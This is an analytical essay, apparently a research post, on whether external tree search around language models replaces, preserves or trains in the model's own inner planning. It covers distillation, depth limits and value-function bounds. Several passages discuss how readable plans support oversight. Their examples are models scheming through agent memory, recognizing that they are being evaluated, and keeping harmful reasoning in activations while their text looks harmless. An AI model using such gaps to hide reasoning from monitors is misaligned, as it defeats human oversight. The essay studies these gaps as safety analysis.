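*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also says that its model makes many questionable assumptions. For language models, the most doubtful is that every task needs its own policy. A commenter on the paper pointed out that GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If tasks share that much, tuning for one also helps with others, and training favours inner search less than the number of tasks would suggest. According to another comment in the same discussion, a large enough network could play chess well using only a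 big collection of learned rules of thumb. In that case, a controller would have little inner search to replace.

### Adding external search to the model

The toy model in the 2019 paper has no term for a controller, so the extension that follows is an illustration and not part of the paper's argument. Let y be the number of bits that external search contributes to each task. If these bits simply add to the others, each task receives

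(P − f(x))/N + x + y

The best x is still N/20, because y does not affect the slope. With 100 tasks, training builds in 5 bits of inner search whether the controller adds nothing or 50 bits. The controller's bits improve the whole system but do not reduce the network's own search. External search replaces inner search only if, for some further reason, more of one reduces the value of the other.

One such reason is that the reward may stop increasing once performance is good enough. Suppose that 12 bits per task earn the full reward in the 100-task case. Without a controller, the network needs about 2.8 bits of inner search to earn it. If the controller supplies 2 bits, the network needs no inner search. Training will then remove the inner search if keeping it has a disadvantage.

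Returns may also diminish gradually. Suppose the model does x units of inner search, the external planner does y units, and the reward is 10·ln(1 + x + y) minus a penalty of x. The penalty could represent a charge on running time, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to discourage mesa-optimizers. The net reward is highest when 10/(1 + x + y) = 1, so x = 9 − y. Each unit of external search removes one unit of inner search, until none is left at y = 9.

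The result reverses if external search makes inner search more productive. Suppose the reward is 10·(1 + y/10)·ln(1 + x), with the same penalty for search. The best x then satisfies (10 + y)/(1 + x) = 1, so x = 9 + y, and each added unit of external search raises the best amount of inner search by one unit.

| External search (y) | Best x if the two do the same job | Best x if external search makes inner search more productive |
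|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 9 | 0 | 18 |

Economists would call the two kinds of search substitutes in the middle column and complements in the right-hand column. Both relations plausibly hold in language model planners. In the Game of 24, a controller can expand the node 4, 10 and 22 to find that those numbers can't make 24, or the network can detect this without any expansion, so one search can replace the other. But the controller can only use steps that the generator proposes, and a generator that looks ahead will propose better steps, which makes every expansion more valuable.

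Yao and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that tree search widened the gap between them on one task and narrowed it on another. On the Game of 24, switching from chain of thought to tree search raised GPT-4's success rate by 70 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by only 16. In the writing exercise, where GPT-4 graded passages from 1 to 10, tree search reduced the gap between the models from 1.77 points to 0.94. Scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ, which may explain part of the narrowing. The comparison is also only weak evidence about planning inside the model, because GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 in many ways besides any inner search it does.

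### Models trained before the search exists

The incentive argument is about what training rewards, so it applies to a network that learns with the external search already in place. Tree of Thoughts adds the search after training, and Yao and colleagues list the lack of extra training as an advantage of their method. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the controller called it, and the controller does not change the model's weights. Any internal search the model learned is therefore still available in every call, however wide or deep the tree.

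The toy model suggests that language models are a likely place to find inner search, since they train on text about an enormous variety of tasks. The tasks share structure, which weakens this inference but does not reverse it. External search can reduce what the network learns only if developers include it in later training. Yao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models to weigh larger choices, such as what to write in the next paragraph. Whether this would reduce inner search depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding a model for reaching the search's answers without the controller gives it an incentive to do the controller's work internally.

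Developers can also replace inner planning with external planning by choosing a weaker model. With the RAP planner, LLaMA-33B solved more Blocksworld problems than GPT-4 did with a chain of thought. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly suggested that the safest route to very capable AI might be to improve the memory and tools around a model such as GPT-4 instead of greatly improving the model itself.

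This strategy works with already trained models and needs no theory of training incentives. But it assumes that weaker models plan less internally and that developers will accept the loss of performance. The loss can be large, as recent models' scores on the Game of 24 show.

### What readable plans let people do

For a finished model, most of the safety case rests on the text that the controller stores. Yao and colleagues claimed that Tree of Thoughts improves both interpretability and "the opportunity for human alignment". They also warned that the method lets models make decisions more autonomously, which could facilitate harmful uses once the models interact with people or outside systems. Their experiments measured success rates and passage quality, but not how well readers understood the model's decisions.

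In the crossword test by Yao and colleagues, a readable tree helped trace some failures to the evaluator's vocabulary. The evaluator sometimes rejected correct words because GPT-4 didn't recognize them. For example, it classified "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned off pruning, the search found correct solutions to four of the 20 puzzles, including three that it could not solve within 100 steps with pruning on. They proposed letting the evaluator look words up.

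Later authors put more weight on control. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) lists the branching factor, depth and scoring policy as settings that engineers can govern and log, which makes a run easier to audit and replay. It recommends a fixed budget of tokens or time so that the search "cannot run away".

*SCOPE* (2026) describes a stricter design for proving theorems. The language model chooses symbolic operations and their arguments, about six per problem on average, and writes no prose. A separate engine returns the state after each operation. The log records the probabilities behind every choice, so an auditor does not have to rely on the model's description of its own reasoning. The developers traced all 101 errors to the last step of the chain. In 55 of them, the model had given its wrong choice a probability of at least 0.9. The log thus shows where the model went wrong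 and how confident it was, but not the computation inside the network that led to the mistake.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the broadest safety claim for readable plans. They discuss language agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and store goals, beliefs and plans as text. Before the agent acts, a second model could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and the program could block any plan that failed. They accept that the network remains opaque, but note that people can understand each other's reasons without reading each other's neurons. To illustrate the possible benefit, they start from an estimated risk of about 10% that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Language agents reduce this to 0.05% under one set of assumptions and to 1.9% under a more cautious set. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed the reductions behind both figures rather than measuring them.

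Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also answer the objection that a model could write plans that secretly serve its own goals. The model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where others could read it. The same holds for a tree search whose controller keeps all the text. But a model that had the same goal in every call could also work out the same scheme each time and store nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the model would not know that its answers were steering an agent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that models sometimes know when they are being evaluated. A model that can recognize a test may also recognize a planner's prompts, so this second argument is harder to rely on now.

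### Why long plans may have to be written down

Korbak and colleagues, who include two of the 2019 authors, give a technical reason to expect important reasoning to appear in text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones, and a late result can return to the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand this writing by default.

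Proponents distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that does so only from habit. The latter might stop if training penalized long answers or if it detected that someone was monitoring it. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) provides evidence that models need written reasoning for complex plans. It reports that current models struggle to discover complex multi-step plans entirely within their activations, and calls their dependence on written reasoning a "crucial safety margin" for monitoring.

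Both papers are about chains of thought, but a controller can tighten the constraint. If it keeps each reply short and carries nothing between calls except the stored text, a plan that is too long for one call has to appear in the nodes. This seems to be the best argument for visible search around a finished model, because it holds even if the network plans as much as before, as long as it cannot complete long plans without writing them down. The design is less suited to reasoning models, which do best when they can write at length in a single reply.

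Written plans can also leave out important reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmful reasoning might take place in a model's activations while its text looks harmless. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that models can write out a deep search and then choose a move by a shallow one. Korbak and colleagues also caution that rewarding particular kinds of reasoning steps during training can make the text a less accurate guide to how a model reaches its decisions. Training a generator on an evaluator's score for every thought would reward reasoning steps in this way.

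Whether a model needs to write down its reasoning also depends on its architecture. Researchers are developing models that can carry out long chains of reasoning in their activations and might not need to write any of it down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats readable reasoning as promising for oversight but says that latent or illegible reasoning could bring significant performance gains. If it does, developers who keep planning in text will have to accept weaker systems than those of competitors who don't.

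## The case that visible search leaves inner planning in place or teaches it to the model

Tree search gives people written plans to inspect, but the model may still plan internally as much as it did before, because the controller that runs the search doesn't change the model's weights. Training on the search results does change them. These results make good training data, and a model trained on them can later produce what the tree found without running a search.

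No single author appears to have combined both arguments into a case against relying on visible search. The case here draws on several researchers, most of whom write about performance rather than safety. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues come closest in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024). They note that planners such as Tree of Thoughts use the model only for inference, so the model's "reasoning ability is not improved", and they suggest that Tree of Thoughts could supply the first training data for a model that searches on its own. They treat both points as reasons to build such a model.

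### What a controller leaves unchanged

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that fits tree search well. Let h_θ(x) be the output of a model with weights θ for an input x. An outer procedure P calls the model, perhaps many times, and returns its own answer, P(h_θ)(x). P cannot modify θ. The model therefore responds to a given prompt in the same way (or with the same probabilities, if it samples) whether the prompt comes from a user or from a controller in the middle of a search. If the activations carry information about a later step in one case, they also do in the other.

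The controller chooses the prompts and the length of the replies. A generator that must stop after one equation has almost no room to search in text. It may also do less latent planning when the prompt asks for one step instead of a whole solution, although the design doesn't ensure this. Evaluator prompts, which account for most of the calls in the Game of 24, can increase search in text by leading the model to try a few continuations before it gives a verdict.

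Fixed weights therefore mean that the model keeps its capacity for inner planning, but they don't show how much capacity it has or how much it uses. Comparing the same model with and without a tree gives a better idea of what a single call can do.

### Chess with and without a tree

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, made this comparison at Google DeepMind. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer only on written game data from chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, the model writes out the legal moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and names the move to play, all in one call.

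The external search puts the model inside an AlphaZero-style Monte Carlo tree search. In chess, the model also works out the position after each move, so the controller needs no separate program that implements the rules. The controller assigns 95% of the prior probability to the five moves with the highest values and spreads the other 5% over all legal moves. It values a new position by the best move available there, and each simulation needs at most one call to the model.

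Schultz and colleagues estimated each player's Elo rating from a tournament of 14,689 chess games. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, with a draw counting as half a point. The last column of the table shows the scores this formula gives for the players' estimated ratings.

| Player | Estimated Elo | Expected score against the model alone |
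|---|---|---|
| Tree search with random rollouts, 100 simulations | 805 | Below 0.001% |
| Model alone | 2923 | 50% |
| Tree search with the model, 100 simulations | 2988 | 59% |
| Tree search with the model, 1,000 simulations | 3157 | 79% |
| Tree search with the model, 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 84% |

In a search with 100 simulations, using the model instead of random rollouts and uniform priors adds 2,183 rating points, while adding that search to the model alone adds only 65. Larger searches help more, but 2,000 simulations take about 12 minutes per move. The ratings are rough because Schultz and colleagues anchored them to ratings from fast games that the search players would have been too slow to play.

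In chess, limiting the tree reduces computation but removes little of the system's ability, because a single call to the model already provides most of the playing strength. An operator who cut the search budget from 2,000 simulations to zero would still have a player rated 2923.

The balance between model and search differs in other games. In Connect Four, the model alone rated only 98 points above search with random rollouts, and 100 simulations added 244. In Hex, the model alone rated 713 points above random-rollout search, and 100 simulations added 171. These figures slightly overstate what search adds, because the model played alone with a cruder method of reading its values, which lowered its rating by about 50 points in chess.

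A high rating from one call does not prove that the network looks ahead. It can't have memorized most of its games, since almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 appeared in its training data. But it could have learned to recognize good moves without working out what follows them. Other researchers have examined the activations of Leela Chess Zero, a network trained alongside a tree search, for direct evidence of look-ahead.

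The model that played "alone" had itself learned from search. Its chess training data contained 54.3 billion move values from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Stockfish spent one second on most of the training positions and 15 seconds on some, usually examining between 350,000 and 700,000 positions per second. Schultz and colleagues converted its scores into chances of winning, so that an advantage of one pawn became about 59%. The network learned to give similar values without the search. An earlier network with only 270 million parameters, trained on Stockfish's values in much the same way, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Schultz and colleagues conclude that training can transfer a remarkably good, though imperfect, approximation of Stockfish's search into a network.

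### Search that stays in the text

Tsilivis and colleagues would call an exact transfer of this kind internalization. New weights θ′ internalize a procedure P if h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x and the new model runs faster than P applied to the old one. Their examples include AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned from its own tree search. Oversight depends partly on how much of the search people can still read after training. Some methods train the model to write out the whole search.

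Stream of Search is the best-known early example. Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with four starting numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They wrote twelve simple search programs, ran them on 500,000 problems, and recorded each run as text, including dead ends and returns to earlier nodes. Only 57% of the runs found a solution. They then trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these records and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems.

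The model trained on the messy searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. The states it visited overlapped most with those of one depth-first program, but the alignment score was only 0.57, so it was not simply copying one of the twelve programs. Gandhi and colleagues then used two methods to train it further on its own successes. The resulting models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the original runs had failed on, and about 4% of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve. A model can therefore go beyond the search it learned from, so the limits of the original program don't reliably predict what the model will do.

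Gandhi and colleagues had the model write down the states, order of exploration and backtracking of its search, but not the values of the states or the reasons for pruning. They expected the model to form internal representations of what the text omitted. An auditor of a Tree of Thoughts log would at least see the evaluator's scores, even if the reasons behind them were unclear.

Schultz and colleagues applied the idea to chess. They built trees up to three moves deep, with a Stockfish value and up to five branches at each node, and converted them into text. They then fine-tuned their chess model on a mixture of 40% written trees and 60% ordinary game data. The prompt specifies the desired depth and breadth. In a single call, the model writes out a tree, passes the values back to the root assuming each side plays its best move, and chooses a move. In one example it first ranked a move to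 d6 highest, then looked one step further along three lines and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model's rating rose as the requested trees got larger.

On a sample of 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time and failed on about 24. This compliance is high, but it is learned rather than enforced by a controller. A separate program could restore some of the lost control by counting the nodes afterwards and rejecting any reply with the wrong shape, but it could not count look-ahead that the model didn't write out.

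Later work moved from games to mathematics. In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran Monte Carlo tree search with a Llama 3 model from Meta, using eight candidate steps at each expansion and 32 iterations. They turned the trees into ordinary prose in which the writer notices a mistake, returns to an earlier step and tries again. After fine-tuning on about 36,000 of these solutions and then reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-70B solved 81.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, up from 65.8%. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, it improved from 10% to 30%. It did this without a controller at test time. A version trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but no search data beforehand did worse, so the search data accounted for part of the improvement.

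In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to list several next steps at once and mark each as worth continuing, a dead end or a solution. An outside program still reads these marks and opens the promising branches as separate calls. On the Game of 24, this method solved 100% of puzzles, compared with 47% for a model that wrote its whole search as one long text and 32% for Tree of Thoughts around a model trained only on correct solutions. The scoring favored Tree of Thoughts, which was credited with a success if any of its first 100 final answers was right. On school mathematics, the new method and Tree of Thoughts were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 62.3%.

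In this design, the outside program can still cap depth and breadth, but the trained generator decides which branches are dead ends. Tree of Thoughts gives that job to a separate evaluator call, which produces a score that an auditor can compare. Tree of Thoughts also produced some of the training trees for open-ended problems, as Gandhi and colleagues had suggested.

Training on written searches does not always work well. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that, in controlled tests on Countdown and Sudoku, the benefit depended on task features such as tree depth. Models could become tied to the search method in their training data, or write far too much. Reinforcement learning then helped models that could backtrack find new, more efficient strategies, so the written search may change after the developer has checked the training examples.

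### Keeping the choice and dropping the alternatives

Researchers can also train the model on the choices made during a search. In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) ran Tree of Thoughts with ten proposed thoughts per node and five kept per level. They then paired each thought on a chosen path with every rejected thought from the same parent. After training on these pairs, the model answered with a plain chain of thought.

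For a chosen thought w and a rejected thought l, the training minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the training discourages changes from the original model. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

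The model learns what the search chose, including arbitrary choices. For the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search that returned only the solution beginning with 13 − 9 = 4 would give three pairs at the first level, each with that step as the winner. One of the losers would be 10 − 4 = 6, although it also leads to 24.

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, fact checking and arithmetic. They chose tasks on which Tree of Thoughts already helped. Their method improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points over the untrained models using chain of thought.

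| Model | Tree of Thoughts | Training on chosen paths only | Training on chosen and rejected thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 39.1% | 38.3% | 40.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 45.8% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 45.8% | 49.1% |

Two of the three trained models matched or beat Tree of Thoughts on average, and the third came close. Tree of Thoughts took about 57.5 times as long to answer. The rejected thoughts made a clear difference, so a complete log of pruned branches, which an auditor would want for inspection, is also valuable training material. In a test on one set of questions, pairs from fewer than 80 questions made LLaMA2-7B worse, pairs from 120 were enough to improve it, and further questions added little. The method doesn't need people to supply correct answers, because the model's own evaluations determine which thoughts are preferred.

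After this training, a reader can still follow the chosen steps but no longer has the controller's record of the alternatives and their scores. The preference for one step over another is now encoded in the model's probabilities. The model may compare alternatives in its activations, or it may only have learned which kinds of step tend to survive a search.

### Steps that leave the text

Training can also remove all the intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this with simple machines that update a state at each step, such as a running total that returns to zero whenever it reaches seven. They trained small transformers to write every intermediate state over 15 to 25 steps, then deleted these states from the training examples a few at a time until the models had to give the final state immediately.

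Models trained from the start to give only the final state failed, but those first trained with written steps often succeeded, even after all the steps were removed. Tsilivis and colleagues studied a related problem, determining whether a hidden selection of bits has an odd or even sum. They proved that a simplified transformer can learn the answer through written steps and then produce it directly, although learning it directly from the data is computationally hard. Readable reasoning can therefore help a network learn a hidden computation that would otherwise be very hard to learn.

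The hidden computation probably differed from the written one. Wider networks learned better than deeper ones of the same size, and sometimes a single layer was enough. If the networks had run through the same states in order, one layer after another, extra layers should have helped most. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the networks found shortcuts that process many inputs at once. These shortcuts were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of input, and accuracy there fell as more written steps disappeared. An auditor could not assume that the old written steps still described how the model reached its answer.

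These experiments used chains of fixed steps, which are much simpler than a search with alternatives and scores, but similar methods exist for language models. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training with two copies of a model. The teacher sees the problem and the first part of a written chain of reasoning, while the student sees only the problem and has to absorb the missing part into its weights. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) applies the idea to search by training a model further on the results of its own backtracking search, so that it gives better answers without searching. *The Depth Ceiling* reports that current models have trouble discovering long plans entirely in their activations, which suggests a limit to such methods. However, that finding concerns plans that models discover on their own, and the experiments with deleted steps show that gradual training can teach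 computations that direct training does not.

Distilling search into text therefore preserves more oversight than distilling it into activations. Both remove the enforced limits on the search, but when the model writes its search out, people can still read much of what it considered. Chain of Preference Optimization is an intermediate case, because it leaves the chosen line of reasoning visible but hides its comparison with the alternatives.

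### Declining to train on the trees

Defenders of visible search reply to the second argument by noting that developers can run the search and keep the log for auditors without training the model on it. Wei and colleagues distinguish the scores that guide a single search from those that developers use to change a model's parameters. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats improving answers at run time and updating the model as separate stages.

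This reply is correct about what the method requires, but developers have an incentive to train the model on the search log. A developer with a slow tree search and a complete log has most of what is needed to build a model that answers much faster. DeepSeek tried using tree search for training while developing its R1 model and abandoned it, but the results for Chain of Preference Optimization show that even a small log can be worth using.

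Declining is also only partly within the developer's control, because a company that builds a planner on another company's model doesn't decide what that model learned earlier. Models may also search in text without any known training on trees. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives examples of OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models returning repeatedly to the same points, much as synthetic traces of Monte Carlo tree search do. The reply also doesn't affect the argument from fixed weights.

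A promise not to train on the trees is harder to check than a depth limit. The planner's log records how many nodes the controller opened, but an auditor would also need the model's training records to see whether the developer later trained on the trees.

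## Whether a depth limit bounds how far ahead the system looks

A depth limit of three means no path in the controller's tree can contain more than three thoughts. Together with the branching limits k and b, it also caps the number of nodes, and therefore the number of model calls. The controller enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the network computes.

A depth limit doesn't guarantee that consequences beyond that depth had no influence on the choice, because they can enter through the text of a thought, the evaluator's reasoning or the training of a value function. An overseer may want that guarantee because a system that picks each step only by what happens within the next three steps would have trouble carrying out a scheme that takes thirty.

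### Plans inside a single thought

Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on a writing exercise in which GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. The tree had a depth of two, with only one intermediate thought, but this thought was a plan for the whole passage. When the evaluator voted on the five candidate plans at the first level, it was already comparing how the fourth paragraph would turn out.

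Yao and colleagues used the same two-level tree for school mathematics problems and yes-or-no reasoning questions. The first level holds a strategy instead of a plan, and the second holds a full solution instead of a passage, so the tree has two levels however many steps the solution takes. With this tree, GPT-4 correctly answered 90% of the mathematics problems and 83% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with 86% and 82% with a chain of thought.

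"Tree of Thoughts: Deliberate Problem Solving with Large Language Models" describes chain-of-thought prompting as a special case of its method, in which the tree has limited depth and breadth. If a whole chain counts as one thought, a depth limit of one allows as much reasoning as fits in a reply. A developer could halve a tree's depth by merging consecutive thoughts in pairs, without changing how far ahead the system plans.

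### Look-ahead in the evaluator

Suppose the first step in a Game of 24 leaves the numbers 5, 5 and 14. The controller's tree is at depth one, with two steps left in the puzzle. Yao and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to try a few continuations before it scores such a node, and here it can quickly confirm that 5 + 5 + 14 = 24. The scoring call has then worked through both remaining steps, so even with a depth limit of one, the controller would choose its first step based on the final result.

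The results with a beam width of one suggest that these scores matter a lot. At that width the controller can't explore two first steps and compare the outcomes, yet it still solved far more puzzles than chain of thought did. Some of the gain may come from having several proposals to choose from, but the controller chose among them using scores it obtained before exploring further.

In the crosswords, the evaluator looked further ahead. After each new word, it checked whether each remaining clue could still have an answer that fit the letters on the board. For example, "hot_l" can still be completed to answer the clue "inn". After the first word, nine clues remain, and the search may not reach the last of them for another nine steps. The evaluator considered each clue separately, so it could miss conflicts between answers that were each possible on their own. Even so, when Yao and colleagues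 stopped the controller from pruning on these judgements, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%.

Any look-ahead in the evaluator's replies doesn't count toward the depth limit, but an auditor can read it if the log keeps the full replies and not just the verdicts.

### Value functions that summarize the future

A trained value function can account for distant consequences without generating any text. For example, Feng and colleagues trained an evaluator on the outcomes of complete attempts, and it could score an unfinished solution without simulating the remaining steps.

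MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being given their rules, uses a value function of this kind in its tree search. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) describes the network as estimating the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a later reward and the discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. Its Atari experiments use a γ of 0.995. A reward 200 steps after the next one therefore counts for 37% as much as the next one, and a search that stops after two steps still takes it into account through the value estimate at the leaf.

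Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and one action gives a reward of 1 immediately while another gives nothing for ten steps and then a reward of 3. The delayed reward has a present value of 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.05, so the second action is slightly better. A search without a value function needs a depth of eleven to find this reward and choose the second action, but a search with an accurate value function makes the same choice at depth one.

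### The look-ahead bound

A standard result in reinforcement learning describes the tradeoff between search depth and value error. Let V\*(s) be the largest discounted total reward obtainable from state s, and let V̂(s) be an estimate of it that is off by at most ε. An h-step planner scores every sequence of h actions by summing the discounted rewards along it and adding γʰ times V̂ of the final state. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest score, then repeats the process from the next state.

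With h = 1, the planner takes the action with the highest r + γV̂(s′), where s′ is the next state. Each of these sums is wrong by at most γε. The chosen action can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2γε, provided that perfect play follows. But the planner can make a similar mistake at the next state and at every state after that. If L is its largest total loss from any state, then

L ≤ 2γε + γL, and so L ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

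*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this proof and credits the result to Singh and Yee, who published it in 1994.

The extension to deeper search uses an equivalence that Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out. An h-step planner acts exactly like a one-step planner that first improves its value function h − 1 times. Each improvement replaces a state's value with the highest r + γV̂(s′) among its actions, which shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. After h − 1 improvements the error is at most γʰ⁻¹ε. Putting this into the one-step bound gives

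loss ≤ 2γʰε / (1 − γ)

The table shows the largest possible loss for γ = 0.9. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 10, so ε = 0.1 is an error of 1% of that maximum.

| Depth h | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 23 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |

Cutting the value error to a tenth improves the guarantee as much as adding 22 levels of search. The computation required for search grows exponentially with depth, as *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. With only two actions per state, a full search to depth 23 covers about 8.4 million sequences. A developer who wants better results therefore has good reason to train a better value function and keep the tree shallow. If the value function has no error, the loss is zero at every depth, so a one-step search accounts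 for long-term consequences as fully as an unlimited search.

The bound describes the worst case and is often loose. With a discount of 0.99, a 1% error in the values could cause a loss of up to 198% by this formula. The bound also assumes that the planner examines every sequence and knows exactly where each action leads. Efroni and colleagues tested algorithms with that exact knowledge in a small grid world, adding errors of up to 0.3 to the value estimates in each round of learning. The algorithms ended closer to the best possible behavior as h increased.

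A planner such as RAP relies on a language model to predict the next state. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a variant of the bound that allows for errors in these predictions. If rewards are at most 1 and values at most 1/(1 − γ), the part due to prediction error simplifies to 2γεₘ / (1 − γ)² at every depth, where εₘ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities for one step. With γ = 0.9 and an error of one percentage point, that part is 1.8. Deeper search reduces the part due to value error but can't bring the bound below 1.8.

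Many language model planners optimize only the final answer's score and don't discount, so γ = 1 and the formula doesn't apply. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, the same argument still limits the loss to at most 2ε per decision, but this bound doesn't improve with depth until the tree reaches finished answers with known scores.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial two-player games in which deeper search led to worse moves. They used minimax search, which passes leaf scores up the tree on the assumption that each player will choose the move that is best for them. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, review this history and extend the finding to Monte Carlo search.

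Extra search can do harm because it gives the evaluator more chances to approve a dead end. Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves 10% of dead ends and its errors are independent. If it scores two dead ends, the chance that it approves at least one is 19%. With ten it is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. A controller that follows the highest score in a large tree may therefore choose the branch that the evaluator overrated most.

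Designers of the 1980s games assigned a win or a loss to each final position independently, so neighboring positions had little in common. Later models with related neighbors did not show the effect. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, first presented in 1985) identified another condition. Minimax got worse with depth when the evaluator recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels. A planner that can check finished answers early should benefit in the same way.

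According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, a 2010 analysis by Nau and others found the effect strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighboring positions and evaluators that give only a few distinct scores. It was not widespread in real games but occurred in parts of chess and in versions of the board game Kalah. The Game of 24 evaluator also gives few distinct scores, since it uses only three labels. That is a reason to test whether more depth helps a language model planner, but it is not evidence that more depth hurts.

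Nguyen and Ramanujan studied UCT in artificial games where a player who is winning always has at least one move that keeps the win. They define the critical rate as the chance that each other move gives up the win. In chess, they estimated a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled. They proved that when the rate is 1, UCT can choose worse moves as it searches more, even if its evaluator is perfect.

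The proof requires an exploration constant of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N nodes. For 100 nodes that is about 330, far more than practical planners use, though experiments also found the effect in a range of these games. With so much exploration, UCT averages over good and bad lines alike. Deep in the tree, good and bad first moves lead to almost the same share of winning positions, so the averages no longer distinguish them. A one-step search with the same perfect evaluator would pick a winning move. Raising a depth limit can therefore make a system less able to choose moves by their distant consequences.

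### Shallow and deep search in MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much MuZero depends on deep search. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and control of three simulated bodies (a double pendulum called Acrobot, a running cheetah and a standing humanoid).

MuZero uses Monte Carlo search to pick moves during training, to produce the targets that the policy network learns to imitate, and to pick moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

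| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step search for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Moves during training | 66.7% |
| Training targets and moves during training | 90.3% |
| Both of these and moves in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. The network that scored 90.3% used no tree search in the test and chose each move from its policy. Some tasks differed greatly from the median, however. Without search in the test, the share of Go games won against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%, and the Acrobot score fell by two thirds. In Sokoban, the share of puzzles solved fell less, from 97% to 85%.

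Hamrick and colleagues tested the effect of depth by capping the training search at one, two, three or five steps, or leaving it uncapped, with the same number of simulations. The trained networks then played without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and a limit of two gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees did help in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but they hurt in the simplified Pacman, where the rank correlation between depth and score was −0.88.

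When the experimenters gave the search 625 simulations in the test instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. They suspected that errors in the learned model of the game were adding up. Replacing that model with an exact simulator improved the median by only about two points, although the Ms. Pacman score more than doubled.

These results fit the bound fairly well. A two-step tree can train a decent Go player because the value at each leaf already estimates how the rest of the game will go. But the bound requires the value function to be accurate everywhere. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the Monte Carlo search with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy and chose the action with the highest value, performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, comparing the values of the five possible moves worked much worse than following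 the policy without any search. The likely reason is that the value function had learned mainly from moves the policy favored and was unreliable for the rest.

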